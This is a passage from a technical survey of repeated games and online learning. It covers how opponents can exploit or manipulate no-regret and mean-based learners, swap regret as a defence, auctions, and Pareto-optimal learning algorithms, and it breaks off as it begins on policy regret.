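The formal definition of exploitability is narrower than the informal one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, and no opponent can earn more than 1 against it. The second condition therefore never holds, so every learner counts as non-exploitable, even one that always cooperates and lets a defector earn 5 per round. That learner is exploitable under DiGiovanni and Tewari's informal definition, under which an opponent should have no incentive to deny the learner a fair payoff.

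DiGiovanni and Tewari present their formal definition as a partial solution. It is hard to work out the best response to a learner that adapts to many kinds of opponent, so they require only that the best response is not a bully. Their definition does not cover an opponent that changes its rule over time to steer the learner, but non-manipulability does.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four ideas to six cases. It uses NashConv as the general-sum version of exploitability, and it uses the informal version of the incentive definition. In "Prisoner's Dilemma with wrecking", either player can also choose to wreck the round, which gives both players 0 whatever the other player does.

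| Case | Payoffs (learner, opponent) | NashConv | Learner below security value? | Opponent above Stackelberg value? | Exploitation under the incentive definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: opponent always insists, learner comes to yield | 0.25, 1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Chicken: learner always yields from the start, opponent insists | 0.25, 1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Chicken: opponent copies the learner's last move, learner alternates | 0.625, 0.625 | 0 | No | No | No |
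| Prisoner's Dilemma: opponent always defects, learner defects | 1, 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with wrecking: opponent always wrecks, learner defects | 0, 0 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both play tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 4 | No | Yes | No |

In the first case, the learner could be a no-swap-regret learner, which is safe and non-manipulable in every game. But its low regret would still make it yield, and Column would earn 1 per round.

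The second learner does not adapt and always plays its half of the equilibrium that is worse for it. Against an insistent Column, it earns the same as the adaptive learner, but against a Column that always yielded, it would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

The learner loses nothing by best-responding to an opponent that copies its last move, although such an opponent may look stubborn because it answers insisting with insisting. The learner can alternate between the two actions. Since the opponent copies the previous round's action, one player then insists while the other yields in each round, and both average 0.625.

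Against a learner that defects in return, constant defection leaves both players with 2 less per round than mutual cooperation would. The defector gains only if the learner keeps cooperating, so constant defection against this learner is a poor strategy rather than exploitation.

The wrecking opponent does more harm, and none of the three yes-or-no tests detects it. The learner's security value is 0 because the opponent can always hold it to 0. NashConv is positive only because the opponent could earn more by defecting. An opponent that cares about its own payoff has no reason to behave this way, so a learner does not need to deter this behavior. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that their algorithm punishes opponents who deny it a fair payoff even when those opponents gain nothing from it, which may be unnecessary.

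### The fairness objection

The incentive definition relies on a standard of fairness for both the learner's fair value V and the opponent's egalitarian payoff E. One could object that it merely calls any outcome exploitation if it departs from its designers' preferred way of dividing the gains.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) includes a game in which what counts as exploitation depends heavily on the standard used. Two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

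| Standard | How often they choose Bach | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Always | 4 | 1 |
| Highest product of payoffs | Half the time | 3 | 1.5 |
| Highest minimum payoff | Never | 2 | 2 |
| Egalitarian solution, using gains over security values | Two rounds in nine | 2.44 | 1.78 |

Suppose the learner is the second player and its opponent always chooses Bach, so the learner can earn at most 1. The opponent is a bully by the egalitarian standard, but if the standard is the highest total payoff, always choosing Bach steers play toward the right outcome.

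The best reply is that the other definitions also depend on a benchmark. Safety uses the security value, so it gives the learner no claim to the gains from cooperation. Non-manipulability uses the Stackelberg value, so it gives the advantage to whoever commits first. In the concert game, it allows whichever player leads to demand their preferred concert in every round, Bach for the first player and Stravinsky for the second. The Stackelberg benchmark is no more neutral than the egalitarian solution. Stastny and colleagues likewise argue that players need some rule for choosing among a game's many equilibria.

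The standards also disagree less often than one might expect from the concert game. Stastny and colleagues call a standard impartial if swapping the players' labels does not change how it ranks outcomes. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, all impartial standards select the fair coin, provided that both players can see it, so using 0.625 as the fair payoff there does not favour the egalitarian standard over the others. Even in asymmetric games, every impartial standard rules out some demands. If one equilibrium pays 15 and 10 and another pays 1 and 11, none ranks the second higher, since it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality.

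This reply shows that some benchmark is necessary, but not that the egalitarian one is correct. A user who wants the learner to accept less favorable bargains can lower V without changing E. DiGiovanni and Tewari concede that a fixed threshold may stop their learner from cooperating with opponents that follow a different but reasonable standard.

### Unbeatable imitation

In symmetric games, where both players have the same options and payoffs, a simpler benchmark is whether the opponent earns more than the learner. Some simple learners do well by this measure. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, studied a rule that copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own last action. They call the rule "essentially unbeatable" in a game if no opponent's total payoff can ever exceed the rule's by more than the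 largest payoff difference possible in a single round.

In Chicken, that difference is 0.75. If the imitator starts by yielding, Column can insist once and go ahead by 0.75. The imitator then insists in every later round, and Column can never increase its lead. An opponent that cares only about its own payoff does best to keep yielding, which earns both players 0.5 per round.

Tit-for-tat is also essentially unbeatable in Chicken. Column gains 0.75 by insisting while the imitator yields, but before it can do so again, it must yield while the imitator insists, which loses the 0.75. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) shows that the same reasoning applies to every symmetric two-player, two-action game.

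In games with three actions, such as rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that knows what the imitator will copy can win every round. Duersch and colleagues proved that the payoff-based rule can lose without limit only in games that contain a similar cycle, in which each action is beaten by another. Tit-for-tat is more vulnerable. In one three-action game where the payoff-based rule is essentially unbeatable, an opponent that cycles through the actions outscores tit-for-tat by 8 every three rounds.

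*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) extended the idea to games with many players, such as those where each player decides whether to contribute to a public good. Ueda calls a strategy unbeatable if a player using it gets a long-run average payoff at least as high as every other player's, whatever the others do.

An unbeatable learner also prevents profitable bullying in Chicken. The two payoffs total at most 1.25 per round, so an opponent that cannot average more than the learner gets at most 0.625, its egalitarian payoff. But being unbeatable can greatly reduce the learner's own payoff. If Column always insists, both imitators end up insisting too, and each crashes with Column in every later round. Each then gets 0 per round, the same as Column, although yielding would have earned it 0.25.

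Comparing the players' payoffs also doesn't show whether they do well together. Constant defection is unbeatable in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a defector never earns less than its opponent. Two constant defectors earn the same amount as each other, and so do two cooperators, but each cooperator earns more than each defector.

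## How changing play beats a no-regret learner

An opponent that commits to one fixed strategy against a best-responding learner earns at most its Stackelberg value. Against some learners, an opponent can earn more by changing its strategy partway through. It first plays so that the learner comes to favor one response. Then it switches to the strategy that earns the most against that response, and keeps profiting until the learner adjusts.

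### Decoy and switch in matching pennies

*Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) describes an algorithm of this kind, PHC-Exploiter. It targets learners that use policy hill climbing (PHC), a reinforcement-learning rule. A PHC learner keeps a probability for each action and, after every round, shifts a little probability to the action with the highest estimated payoff. PHC-Exploiter uses the learner's recent actions to estimate these probabilities and how fast they are changing.

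Chang and Kaelbling analysed matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player shows heads or tails. The learner wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match, and the opponent wins 1 from the learner if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and average 0. PHC-Exploiter instead follows a cycle:

1. The learner starts out always showing heads, and the opponent always shows tails. The opponent wins every round at first, but its profit falls to zero as the learner shifts towards showing heads only half the time.
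2. The learner keeps shifting until it always shows tails. Meanwhile the opponent slowly raises its own share of heads from zero to a half, and loses a little.
3. The opponent jumps to always showing heads, and wins every round again. The same steps then follow with heads and tails swapped.

Suppose the learner needs N rounds to move from always heads to always tails. The winning and decoy stages each last N/2 rounds, and the opponent gains N/4 points in the first and loses N/12 in the second. A full cycle contains two of each stage, so the opponent gains N/3 points in 2N rounds, or 1/6 per round. (Chang and Kaelbling measure time so that N is 1, which makes the gain 1/3 per cycle.) In their experiment, PHC-Exploiter averaged 0.08 per round against WoLF-PHC, a variant that changes its speed depending on whether it is winning. It fell short of 1/6 because it had to estimate the learner's behaviour.

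Over a full cycle the opponent shows heads half the time, so the learner would have broken even with either fixed action. Its regret is therefore 1/6 per round and never shrinks, so PHC is not a no-regret learner.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that no opponent can do this to a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, or in any other game where the payoffs add up to a constant. A no-regret learner averages at least about its security value in any game, so when the payoffs add up to a constant, the opponent can average no more than about its own game value.

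Against exponential weights, the regret bound limits an opponent's winnings in matching pennies to about 333 points in 10,000 rounds and about 3,330 in a million. At 0.08 points per round, PHC-Exploiter would win 800 points in 10,000 rounds and 80,000 in a million. Chang and Kaelbling also ran PHC-Exploiter against a learner of the exponential-weights type, but reported only that PHC-Exploiter earned at least its equilibrium payoff.

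### Learners that follow past totals

In general-sum games, the learner's low regret does not limit the opponent's payoff in this way, because the opponent can gain without the learner losing. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent that knows the payoffs can earn about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating its best commitment, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if the learner's other actions can always do at least as well.

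Whether the opponent can earn more than this depends on the learning rule. Many common rules are mean-based, a term that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let σᵢ(t) be the total that action i would have earned if the learner had played it in every round up to t. In a game of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if

whenever σᵢ(t) < σⱼ(t) − γT for some action j, the learner plays i with probability at most γ.

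A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. In a game of T rounds, if an action trails by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows.

Exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge, is mean-based. With η = 0.01, an action that is 1,000 points behind is about 21,000 times less likely to be chosen than the leading action. Follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to the totals before picking the highest, is also mean-based. Plain follow the leader is mean-based too, but it is not a no-regret rule.

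A learner that ranks actions by total payoff ignores when those payoffs came. An action that did well long ago but has done badly since can keep the highest total for many rounds, and during that time the opponent can predict what the learner will do.

This weakness does no lasting harm if the learner has low regret and only two actions, as in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the rounds in which it played one of them. Replacing that action in exactly those rounds would have produced the same total as playing the other action throughout, and low regret means that this would have gained almost nothing. The action was therefore close to a best response to the opponent's average play in those rounds, so the opponent earned at most about its Stackelberg value in them. With three actions the argument fails, because replacing one action by another no longer amounts to playing a single action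 throughout. (A no-swap-regret learner keeps the protection with any number of actions.)

### A three-action example

Deng and colleagues use the following game to prove that the opponent can get more than its Stackelberg value. The opponent chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and each cell lists the opponent's payoff first. The number e is small and positive.

| | Learner left | Learner middle | Learner right |
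|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent top** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right, and no fixed strategy gives it a positive average payoff. If the opponent plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against right and exactly 0 against left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0, which it can get by always playing top.

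Suppose the opponent plays top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second half, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total. The table shows this game over 10,000 rounds with e = 0.1.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end (left, middle, right) | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | top | left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | bottom | left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
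| 5,501–10,000 | bottom | right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

The opponent averages 0.9 per round. With e = 0.01, the learner would stop playing left after only 50 rounds of bottom, and the opponent would average 0.99. Deng and colleagues let e shrink as the game gets longer, so the opponent's average approaches 1. The same schedule works against every mean-based learner.

The learner has no regret at the end. It earned 500 points from left in the first half, lost them after the switch, and earned nothing from right, for a total of 0. Always playing middle or always playing right would also have earned 0. Middle would have earned 1 point in each of the last 4,500 rounds, but its losses in the first half would have cancelled that gain.

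A learner using exponential weights with η = 0.01 randomizes for longer between actions with similar totals. The opponent then averages about 0.73, while the learner's regret is still only about 0.004 per round.

The attack helps the opponent much more than it hurts the learner. If the opponent had committed to top, the learner would have earned 0.1 per round, or 1,000 points. Under the attack, the learner loses those 1,000 points and the opponent earns 9,000. The learner ends up with its security value of 0, so it is safe, but it is manipulable.

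By round 10,000, middle's total payoff has caught up with right's, so if play continued, the opponent would soon lose 2 in each further round of bottom.

### Planning the best attack

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its totals, so an opponent can treat the totals as the position of an object that it steers. Deng and colleagues turn the search for the best attack into a control problem on this basis. The space of possible totals divides into regions, one for each action of the learner, according to which action is in the lead. Each strategy of the opponent moves the totals in a particular direction. If the opponent plays mix αᵢ for a share tᵢ of the game while the learner's action bᵢ leads, its average payoff is

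U = Σᵢ tᵢ · u(αᵢ, bᵢ),

where u is the opponent's payoff in a single round. The highest U that any path achieves is also the most that an opponent with a schedule fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner.

Only the differences between totals matter, so with three actions the path can be plotted in two dimensions. The first coordinate is left's lead over right, and the second is middle's lead over right, both divided by the number of rounds. In the example, the path starts at (0, 0) and runs through left's region to (0.05, −0.5). It then turns, enters right's region at (0, −0.45) and ends at (−0.45, 0), on the border of middle's region.

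Two facts simplify the search. Inside one region, the opponent can replace several strategies with their average without changing its payoff, so it needs to change direction only at borders. The map also looks the same at every scale, so the opponent can repeat indefinitely any path that returns to its starting point or to a larger copy of it. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best attack needs no more steps than the learner has actions, either in one pass from the origin or in such a loop. They left open how to find the best attack, even with a slow algorithm.

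Later work found that no fast method solves this problem in general unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved the first such result, for opponents of follow the leader, in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. They turn a network of one-way roads between towns into a game in which the opponent earns the full payoff in every round only if its moves trace a tour that visits each town once and returns to the start. Finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. But their proof concerns a difference of one point, between T and T − 1, which hardly matters to an opponent in a long game.

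*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed most of this gap. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) had already shown that planning against exponential weights is hard even if the opponent accepts a small fixed loss per round. The 2026 paper extended this result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, and to opponents that may randomise in each round.

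This hardness gives learners only limited protection. In the hard games, the number of actions grows with the length of play, so the theorem does not cover a small game played for a long time. An opponent also needs only an attack that beats its Stackelberg value, even if it isn't the best attack, and in the three-action game a single switch is enough.

### Unknown payoffs and several learners

The attack in the three-action game relies on the opponent knowing the learner's payoffs. Suppose the learner loses only 0.5, instead of 1, when it plays middle against top. Middle then takes the lead after the opponent has played bottom for 2,500 rounds, and an opponent that kept to the old schedule would lose 5,000 points in the remaining 2,500 rounds. It would average −0.1 per round, worse than if it had always played top.

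Research on opponents that don't know the payoffs has the more modest aim of reaching the Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues found that this is impossible against no-regret learners in general but possible against some predictable ones. If the learner has two actions and always moves towards the better response, the opponent can use binary search to find the point where the best response changes. In Powers and Shoham's game, Column should play right if Row plays up more than a third of the time. If Row doesn't know this threshold, it can play up half the time and see Column move towards right, then a quarter of the time and see Column move towards left, then three eighths of the time, and so on. After ten trials, Row knows the threshold to within a thousandth.

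Row must then decide how far from the threshold to stay. If Row stays very close, a wrong response barely lowers Column's payoff, so even a low-regret Column can make many of them. If Row stays further away, it gives up some of its own payoff in every round. Zhang and colleagues show that, at the best distance, Row falls short of its Stackelberg value by a total of order √(T·f) over T rounds, where f is the learner's total regret. If f grows like √T, the total shortfall grows like T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero as T grows.

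Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds this kind of exploration needs grows exponentially with the number of actions the opponent has. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that get help from a machine-learning model, either a simulator of the learner or a prediction of its payoffs. In a large set of games, a sufficiently accurate simulator reduces the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial.

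Handina and colleagues prove that an opponent using a payoff prediction that may be wrong cannot, in general, guarantee itself both nearly its Stackelberg value if the prediction is good and low regret if it is bad. Powers and Shoham's game suggests why. Row leads by playing up, although down would earn it 1 more whatever Column does, so its regret grows every round. Row benefits from leading only if Column responds as predicted.

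Facing several learners also weakens the opponent's position. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners that earn 1 each whenever they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The opponent earns 1 in one outcome and 0 in the other. If the learners start with the outcome that pays the opponent 0, they have no regret and stay there, even though the opponent's Stackelberg value is 1. That value assumes that the learners settle on the equilibrium that is best for the opponent. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee based on the equilibrium that is worst for the opponent, counting equilibria in which the learners' choices are correlated.

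### Noise and the profit left in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, an opponent can still make a profit that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In matching pennies against exponential weights, it can do this by alternating heads and tails. It shows heads when the learner is evenly split, which earns 0 on average. The learner is then slightly more likely to play heads, so the opponent shows tails and earns about η, the learning rate. The two rounds cancel out in the learner's totals, which returns the learner to an even split, and the opponent can repeat the two moves. With η = 0.01, this earns about 50 points in 10,000 rounds.

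Assos and colleagues prove that similar alternation earns an amount proportional to ηT in many zero-sum games. An opponent can also earn an amount proportional to 1/η by exploiting the time a learner takes to abandon bad actions. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that earn at least the larger of these two amounts, up to constants that depend on the game, which matches the most that the learner's regret allows. A learner can limit both amounts by setting η close to 1/√T, and the opponent's profit then grows like √T.

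Real learners often work from inaccurate totals. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give the example of a goalkeeper who learns where a penalty taker tends to shoot, partly from unreliable scouting reports. They ask whether such noise protects a learner that also lowers its learning rate over time.

Under certain conditions, an opponent that repeats one fixed strategy against a no-regret learner earns only a bounded total, however long the game lasts, largely because the learning rate falls. An opponent that varies its play can still earn on the order of √T over T rounds when the learning rate falls like 1/√t, provided that some strategy beats the learner's average response. This opponent needs to know the learning rule and that average response, but it doesn't need to see the noise in the learner's responses.

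Noise helps the learner more if errors accumulate and the learning rate falls slowly. The errors then push the learner into near-certain choices, and small changes in its totals no longer affect its play. If the learning rate falls like t^(−1/4), an opponent who alternates in matching pennies earns on the order of T^(3/4) without noise. With accumulating noise, no schedule of play fixed in advance earns more than the order of √T.

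These results cover only zero-sum games. In the three-action game, small errors don't stop the attack, because it works against every mean-based learner, including follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds noise on purpose.

### Auctions

Auctions are the main application, because advertisers use learning algorithms to bid in very large numbers of them. Braverman and colleagues studied a seller that auctions one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies. If the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can design a sequence of auctions that extracts nearly all of the buyer's value. The seller could earn much less from a strategic buyer.

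A rival bidder can exploit a learner too, but only if the learner's value is uncertain. In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) analysed auctions in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays its own bid. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the opponent cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a mean-based no-regret learner. For any plan of the opponent's, they constructed another that earns almost as much and against which bidding zero is nearly the learner's best fixed response, so the opponent could have earned about the same by committing to its average mix of bids.

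The result changes if the learner's value is private and redrawn each round. In Rubinstein and Zhao's example, the item is worth 1 to the opponent and 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two to the learner, which also wins ties. The opponent first bids zero for many rounds. A bid of zero would have won the learner all of those rounds, so it builds up the best record, and the learner keeps bidding zero when the opponent starts to outbid it.

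The learner loses more from being outbid when it values the item highly, so its past payoffs first favor bidding above zero at high values. The opponent therefore starts by outbidding the learner rarely enough that it bids zero whatever its value. The opponent then outbids it more often, accepting that the learner will bid more when its value is high. A fixed mix of bids can suit only one of the learner's possible values well, while this schedule earns the opponent a good share of what is possible for each value in turn. The opponent's advantage over its Stackelberg value grows in proportion to the number of values the learner can have.

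An employer can also exploit a learning worker's predictable responses by changing the contract over time, according to work by Guruganesh and colleagues that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe. The employer's advantage over offering one fixed contract can shrink if it doesn't know when the relationship will end.

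## What stronger regret guarantees protect, and what they do not

The attack in the three-action game leaves the learner with no ordinary regret, because middle's earlier losses cancel the gain it would have brought later. Swap regret groups the rounds by the action the learner took, so the earlier losses no longer offset the later gain.

### Swap regret

Let f be a rule that replaces each action with another action or leaves it as it is. After n rounds, the swap regret per round is

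(1/n) × max over f of Σᵢ [ uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ) ],

where uᵢ(a) is again the payoff that action a would have brought in round i, and aᵢ is the action the learner took. One possible rule replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret.

In the three-action game, the best swap rule replaces right with middle and keeps left unchanged. It would gain the learner 1 point in each of 4,500 rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 0.45 per round even though its ordinary regret is zero.

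A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret per round falls to zero whatever the opponent does. Hartline explains that a learner that plays different actions at different times has some information that distinguishes those times, and low swap regret means that it has made full use of that information.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to build such a learner from any no-regret algorithm. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its k actions. In every round it takes four steps:

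1. Each copy outputs a probability for every action.
2. The learner finds probabilities α that reproduce themselves. If it picks the copy for action a with probability αₐ, and then draws an action from that copy's output, it must end up playing each action a with probability αₐ.
3. It draws its action from α.
4. It observes what every action would have earned, and feeds these payoffs to each copy after multiplying them by that copy's αₐ.

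Suppose that in Chicken, the copy for yielding outputs an 80% chance of yielding and the copy for insisting outputs a 40% chance of yielding. The learner then yields with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

Step 4 evaluates each copy on the rounds in which the learner plays that copy's action. If the copy for right has low ordinary regret, the learner would have gained little by switching to any other single action in the rounds where it played right. Step 2 ensures that the copies' payoffs add up to the learner's payoff, so if each copy has regret of at most r, the learner's swap regret is at most kr.

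When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a refined version of the method with exponential weights keeps swap regret per round below 2√(k ln k / n), where k is the number of actions and n is the number of rounds. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.036, compared with 0.021 for ordinary regret. The bounds imply that reaching a given level of swap regret takes k times as many rounds as reaching the same level of ordinary regret.

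### Why low swap regret prevents manipulation

Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no opponent can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. They grouped the rounds by the learner's action. Let x be the opponent's average mix of actions in the rounds where the learner played b. If the learner has no swap regret, b was a best response to x. The opponent therefore averaged no more in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to x, which is at most its Stackelberg value. This bound holds for every action b, so it holds for the whole game.

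A real learner always has a little swap regret left. Hartline shows that if it amounts to r per round, the opponent's average payoff is at most

(Stackelberg value) + C·r,

where C is a constant that depends on the game. In the three-action game C is 2. Right is within r of a best response only if the opponent plays top with a probability of at least (1 − r)/2, and against right the opponent then earns at most 2r. The attack on the mean-based learner reached this limit exactly, since the swap regret was 0.45 and the opponent averaged 0.9.

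The learner's payoffs in this game range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound on its swap regret to about 0.073 over 10,000 rounds. An opponent facing Blum and Mansour's learner can therefore average at most about 0.15 per round. Over a million rounds, this maximum falls to about 0.015.

The learner escapes the attack because each copy has its own record. When the opponent switches from top to bottom, the copy for left still has a record dominated by the first 5,000 rounds, so the learner keeps playing left for a while and then moves to right, as before. But the learner hardly ever played right in the first half, so nearly all the data in the copy for right come from rounds of bottom, in which middle earns 1 and right earns 0. That copy shifts to middle almost at once, and the opponent then loses 2 in every further round of bottom instead of gaining 2.

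The constant C can be very large if the learner is almost indifferent between two actions. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent earns 1 if the learner plays left and 0 if it plays right. The learner earns ε more from right, so the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. If ε is 0.01 and the learner plays left half the time, its swap regret is only 0.005 per round, but the opponent averages 0.5. The theorem still holds in the long run, but it does little to limit the opponent's payoff until the learner's swap regret is very low.

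### The converse

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that if a learning algorithm has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, an opponent in some game can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value would give it over the same number of rounds.

They construct the game from the algorithm's own mistakes. The opponent has enough actions to reproduce the bad sequence of payoffs, so the learner behaves as it did on that sequence. Let f be the replacement rule that would have gained the learner R. When the opponent plays x and the learner plays b, the opponent's payoff is

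½ × [ u(x, f(b)) − u(x, b) ],

where u is the learner's payoff. The opponent thus earns half of whatever the learner would have gained by following f, which comes to R/2 over the whole sequence. An opponent that commits to a fixed mix earns nothing, because the learner best-responds and following f would not improve on a best response. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most 0.

For the three-action game, f replaces right with middle. The formula then gives the opponent 0.5 when it plays bottom against right, −0.5 when it plays top against right, and 0 otherwise. Deng and colleagues' payoffs against right are these values multiplied by four.

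The converse shows only that the learner is manipulable in some game. The opponent's payoffs in that game may be contrived, and the learner may never play it.

### Pareto-optimal learning algorithms

Holding the opponent to its Stackelberg value doesn't necessarily help the learner. In some contract games, both sides do better if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, therefore compared algorithms by the learner's own payoff. In their model, the learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. It commits to an algorithm, and the opponent then plays whatever sequence of actions earns it the most against that algorithm.

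One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible opponent and lastingly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider proved that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but that in some games another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights and its relatives. Their example gives the learner these payoffs:

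| | Opponent plays N | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Learner plays B** | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Learner plays C** | −1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first half of the game, the opponent plays Y two thirds of the time. This gives B and C equal totals, so by playing Y slightly more often, the opponent can get a mean-based learner to play C. In the second half, the opponent always plays N. C's total immediately falls below B's, and B leads until the end. The learner averages 1/6 in the first half and −1/6 in the second, so its overall average is 0, its security value. It would have gained 1/12 more per round by playing A whenever it played B.

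The learner would do at least as well, and better against some opponents, with an algorithm that made this pattern of play impossible. An opponent that wanted the pattern would then have to choose another from the learner's menu, the set of average patterns that an opponent can bring about. Every pattern on a no-regret learner's menu gives the learner at least its security value. The better algorithm does not have to guarantee no swap regret.

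A no-swap-regret learner's menu consists of the patterns of play in which the opponent repeats a fixed mix of actions and the learner best-responds, together with all averages of these patterns. Every no-swap-regret algorithm has this same menu, so an opponent has no reason to prefer one to another. Except in degenerate cases with weakly dominated actions, every no-regret learner's menu contains this one, because any no-regret learner comes to best-respond to a mix that the opponent keeps repeating. Therefore, in matrix games, no stronger regret guarantee can shrink the menu further.

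Pareto optimality is a weak recommendation, however, because infinitely many algorithms have it and some of them have high regret. One such algorithm always plays the learner's action from the outcome the learner likes best. In Chicken, this algorithm insists in every round. It earns 1 against a Column with the usual payoffs, which does best to yield, and 0 against a Column that prefers to insist whatever the learner does. Pareto optimality is a reason to avoid multiplicative weights in some games, but it does not settle whether a player should yield or insist in Chicken.

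### Private information and several moves

The results so far apply to games in which each player simply picks an action. In many auctions, a bidder first learns its private value for the item, and in poker or bargaining, a player moves several times. In such games, the learner chooses a plan that specifies what to do in each situation.

Mansour and colleagues showed that, in games with private information, running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each private value does not always protect the learner. In some simple games, an opponent can still keep earning more than its Stackelberg value. Suppose a bidder's value is either high or low. The algorithm for high values pools all the rounds in which it made a certain bid, regardless of what the bidder would have bid at a low value. The bid can be a best response on average across those rounds but a poor one in some of them, and an opponent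 that changes its play over time can profit from this.

One could treat each complete plan as a single action, but the number of plans grows very quickly. A bidder with ten possible values and ten possible bids has ten billion plans. Swap regret is also ambiguous for a bidder that randomises. Suppose a bidder with two possible values bids high half the time at each. It might be choosing between "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". A rule that replaces plans can give different results in the two cases, even though the probability of a high bid at each value is the same.

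Mansour and colleagues found one version of swap regret that is sufficient to prevent manipulation and a weaker one that is necessary, but they could not prove that any version is both. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that "profile swap regret" is both. It splits the average pattern of joint play into parts, each of which pairs one strategy of the learner with one strategy of the opponent, and measures how much the learner would have gained in each part by switching to a best response. Profile swap regret is the smallest total gain over all such splits.

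A learner is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret per round goes to zero. Profile swap regret is NP-hard to compute from a given record of play, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Even so, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues constructed an efficient algorithm that keeps total profile swap regret at order √T over T rounds. An opponent can then beat its Stackelberg value by a total of at most order √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. No earlier efficient algorithm had such a guarantee.

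The learner must be able to observe the opponent's actions. If it observes only the payoff each of its own plans would have received, it needs the stronger condition that Mansour and colleagues had shown to be sufficient.

### Why a non-manipulable learner still gives way in Chicken

All of these guarantees limit the opponent to its Stackelberg value. In Chicken that value is 1, the highest payoff in the table, so a no-swap-regret Row still yields to an insistent Column and earns 0.25 per round. Row's swap regret is zero, because insisting instead of yielding would have caused a crash every time.

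A better algorithm of the same type would not help. Against every no-regret Row, Column can choose either the fair coin, which gives each player 0.625, or the pattern in which Column insists and Row yields. The second option is available because it consists of a fixed action and the best response to it. Column earns 1 from that pattern, so it has no reason to choose the coin.

Row would have to insist in at least 37.5% of the rounds to hold an insistent Column to an average of 0.625. In each of those rounds, Row earns 0.25 less than it would have by yielding, so its regret would be at least 0.094 per round however long the game lasts. A learner with vanishing regret therefore cannot stop this Column from profiting by bullying.

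How much non-manipulability protects a learner thus depends on how much a leader can gain by committing to a fixed strategy. In the three-action game, the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, so non-manipulability prevents an attack worth 0.9 per round. But in Powers and Shoham's game, Row's best commitment leaves Column with almost exactly its security value, and low swap regret does not improve Column's share.

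Like ordinary regret, swap regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it does not account for how Column might have reacted if Row had held out.

### Policy regret

Policy regret includes some of the opponent's reactions. Merhav and colleagues in 2002, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari in 2012, developed it for environments with a memory, in which the payoff in round i depends on the learner's last m actions as well as its current one. The learner's policy regret is

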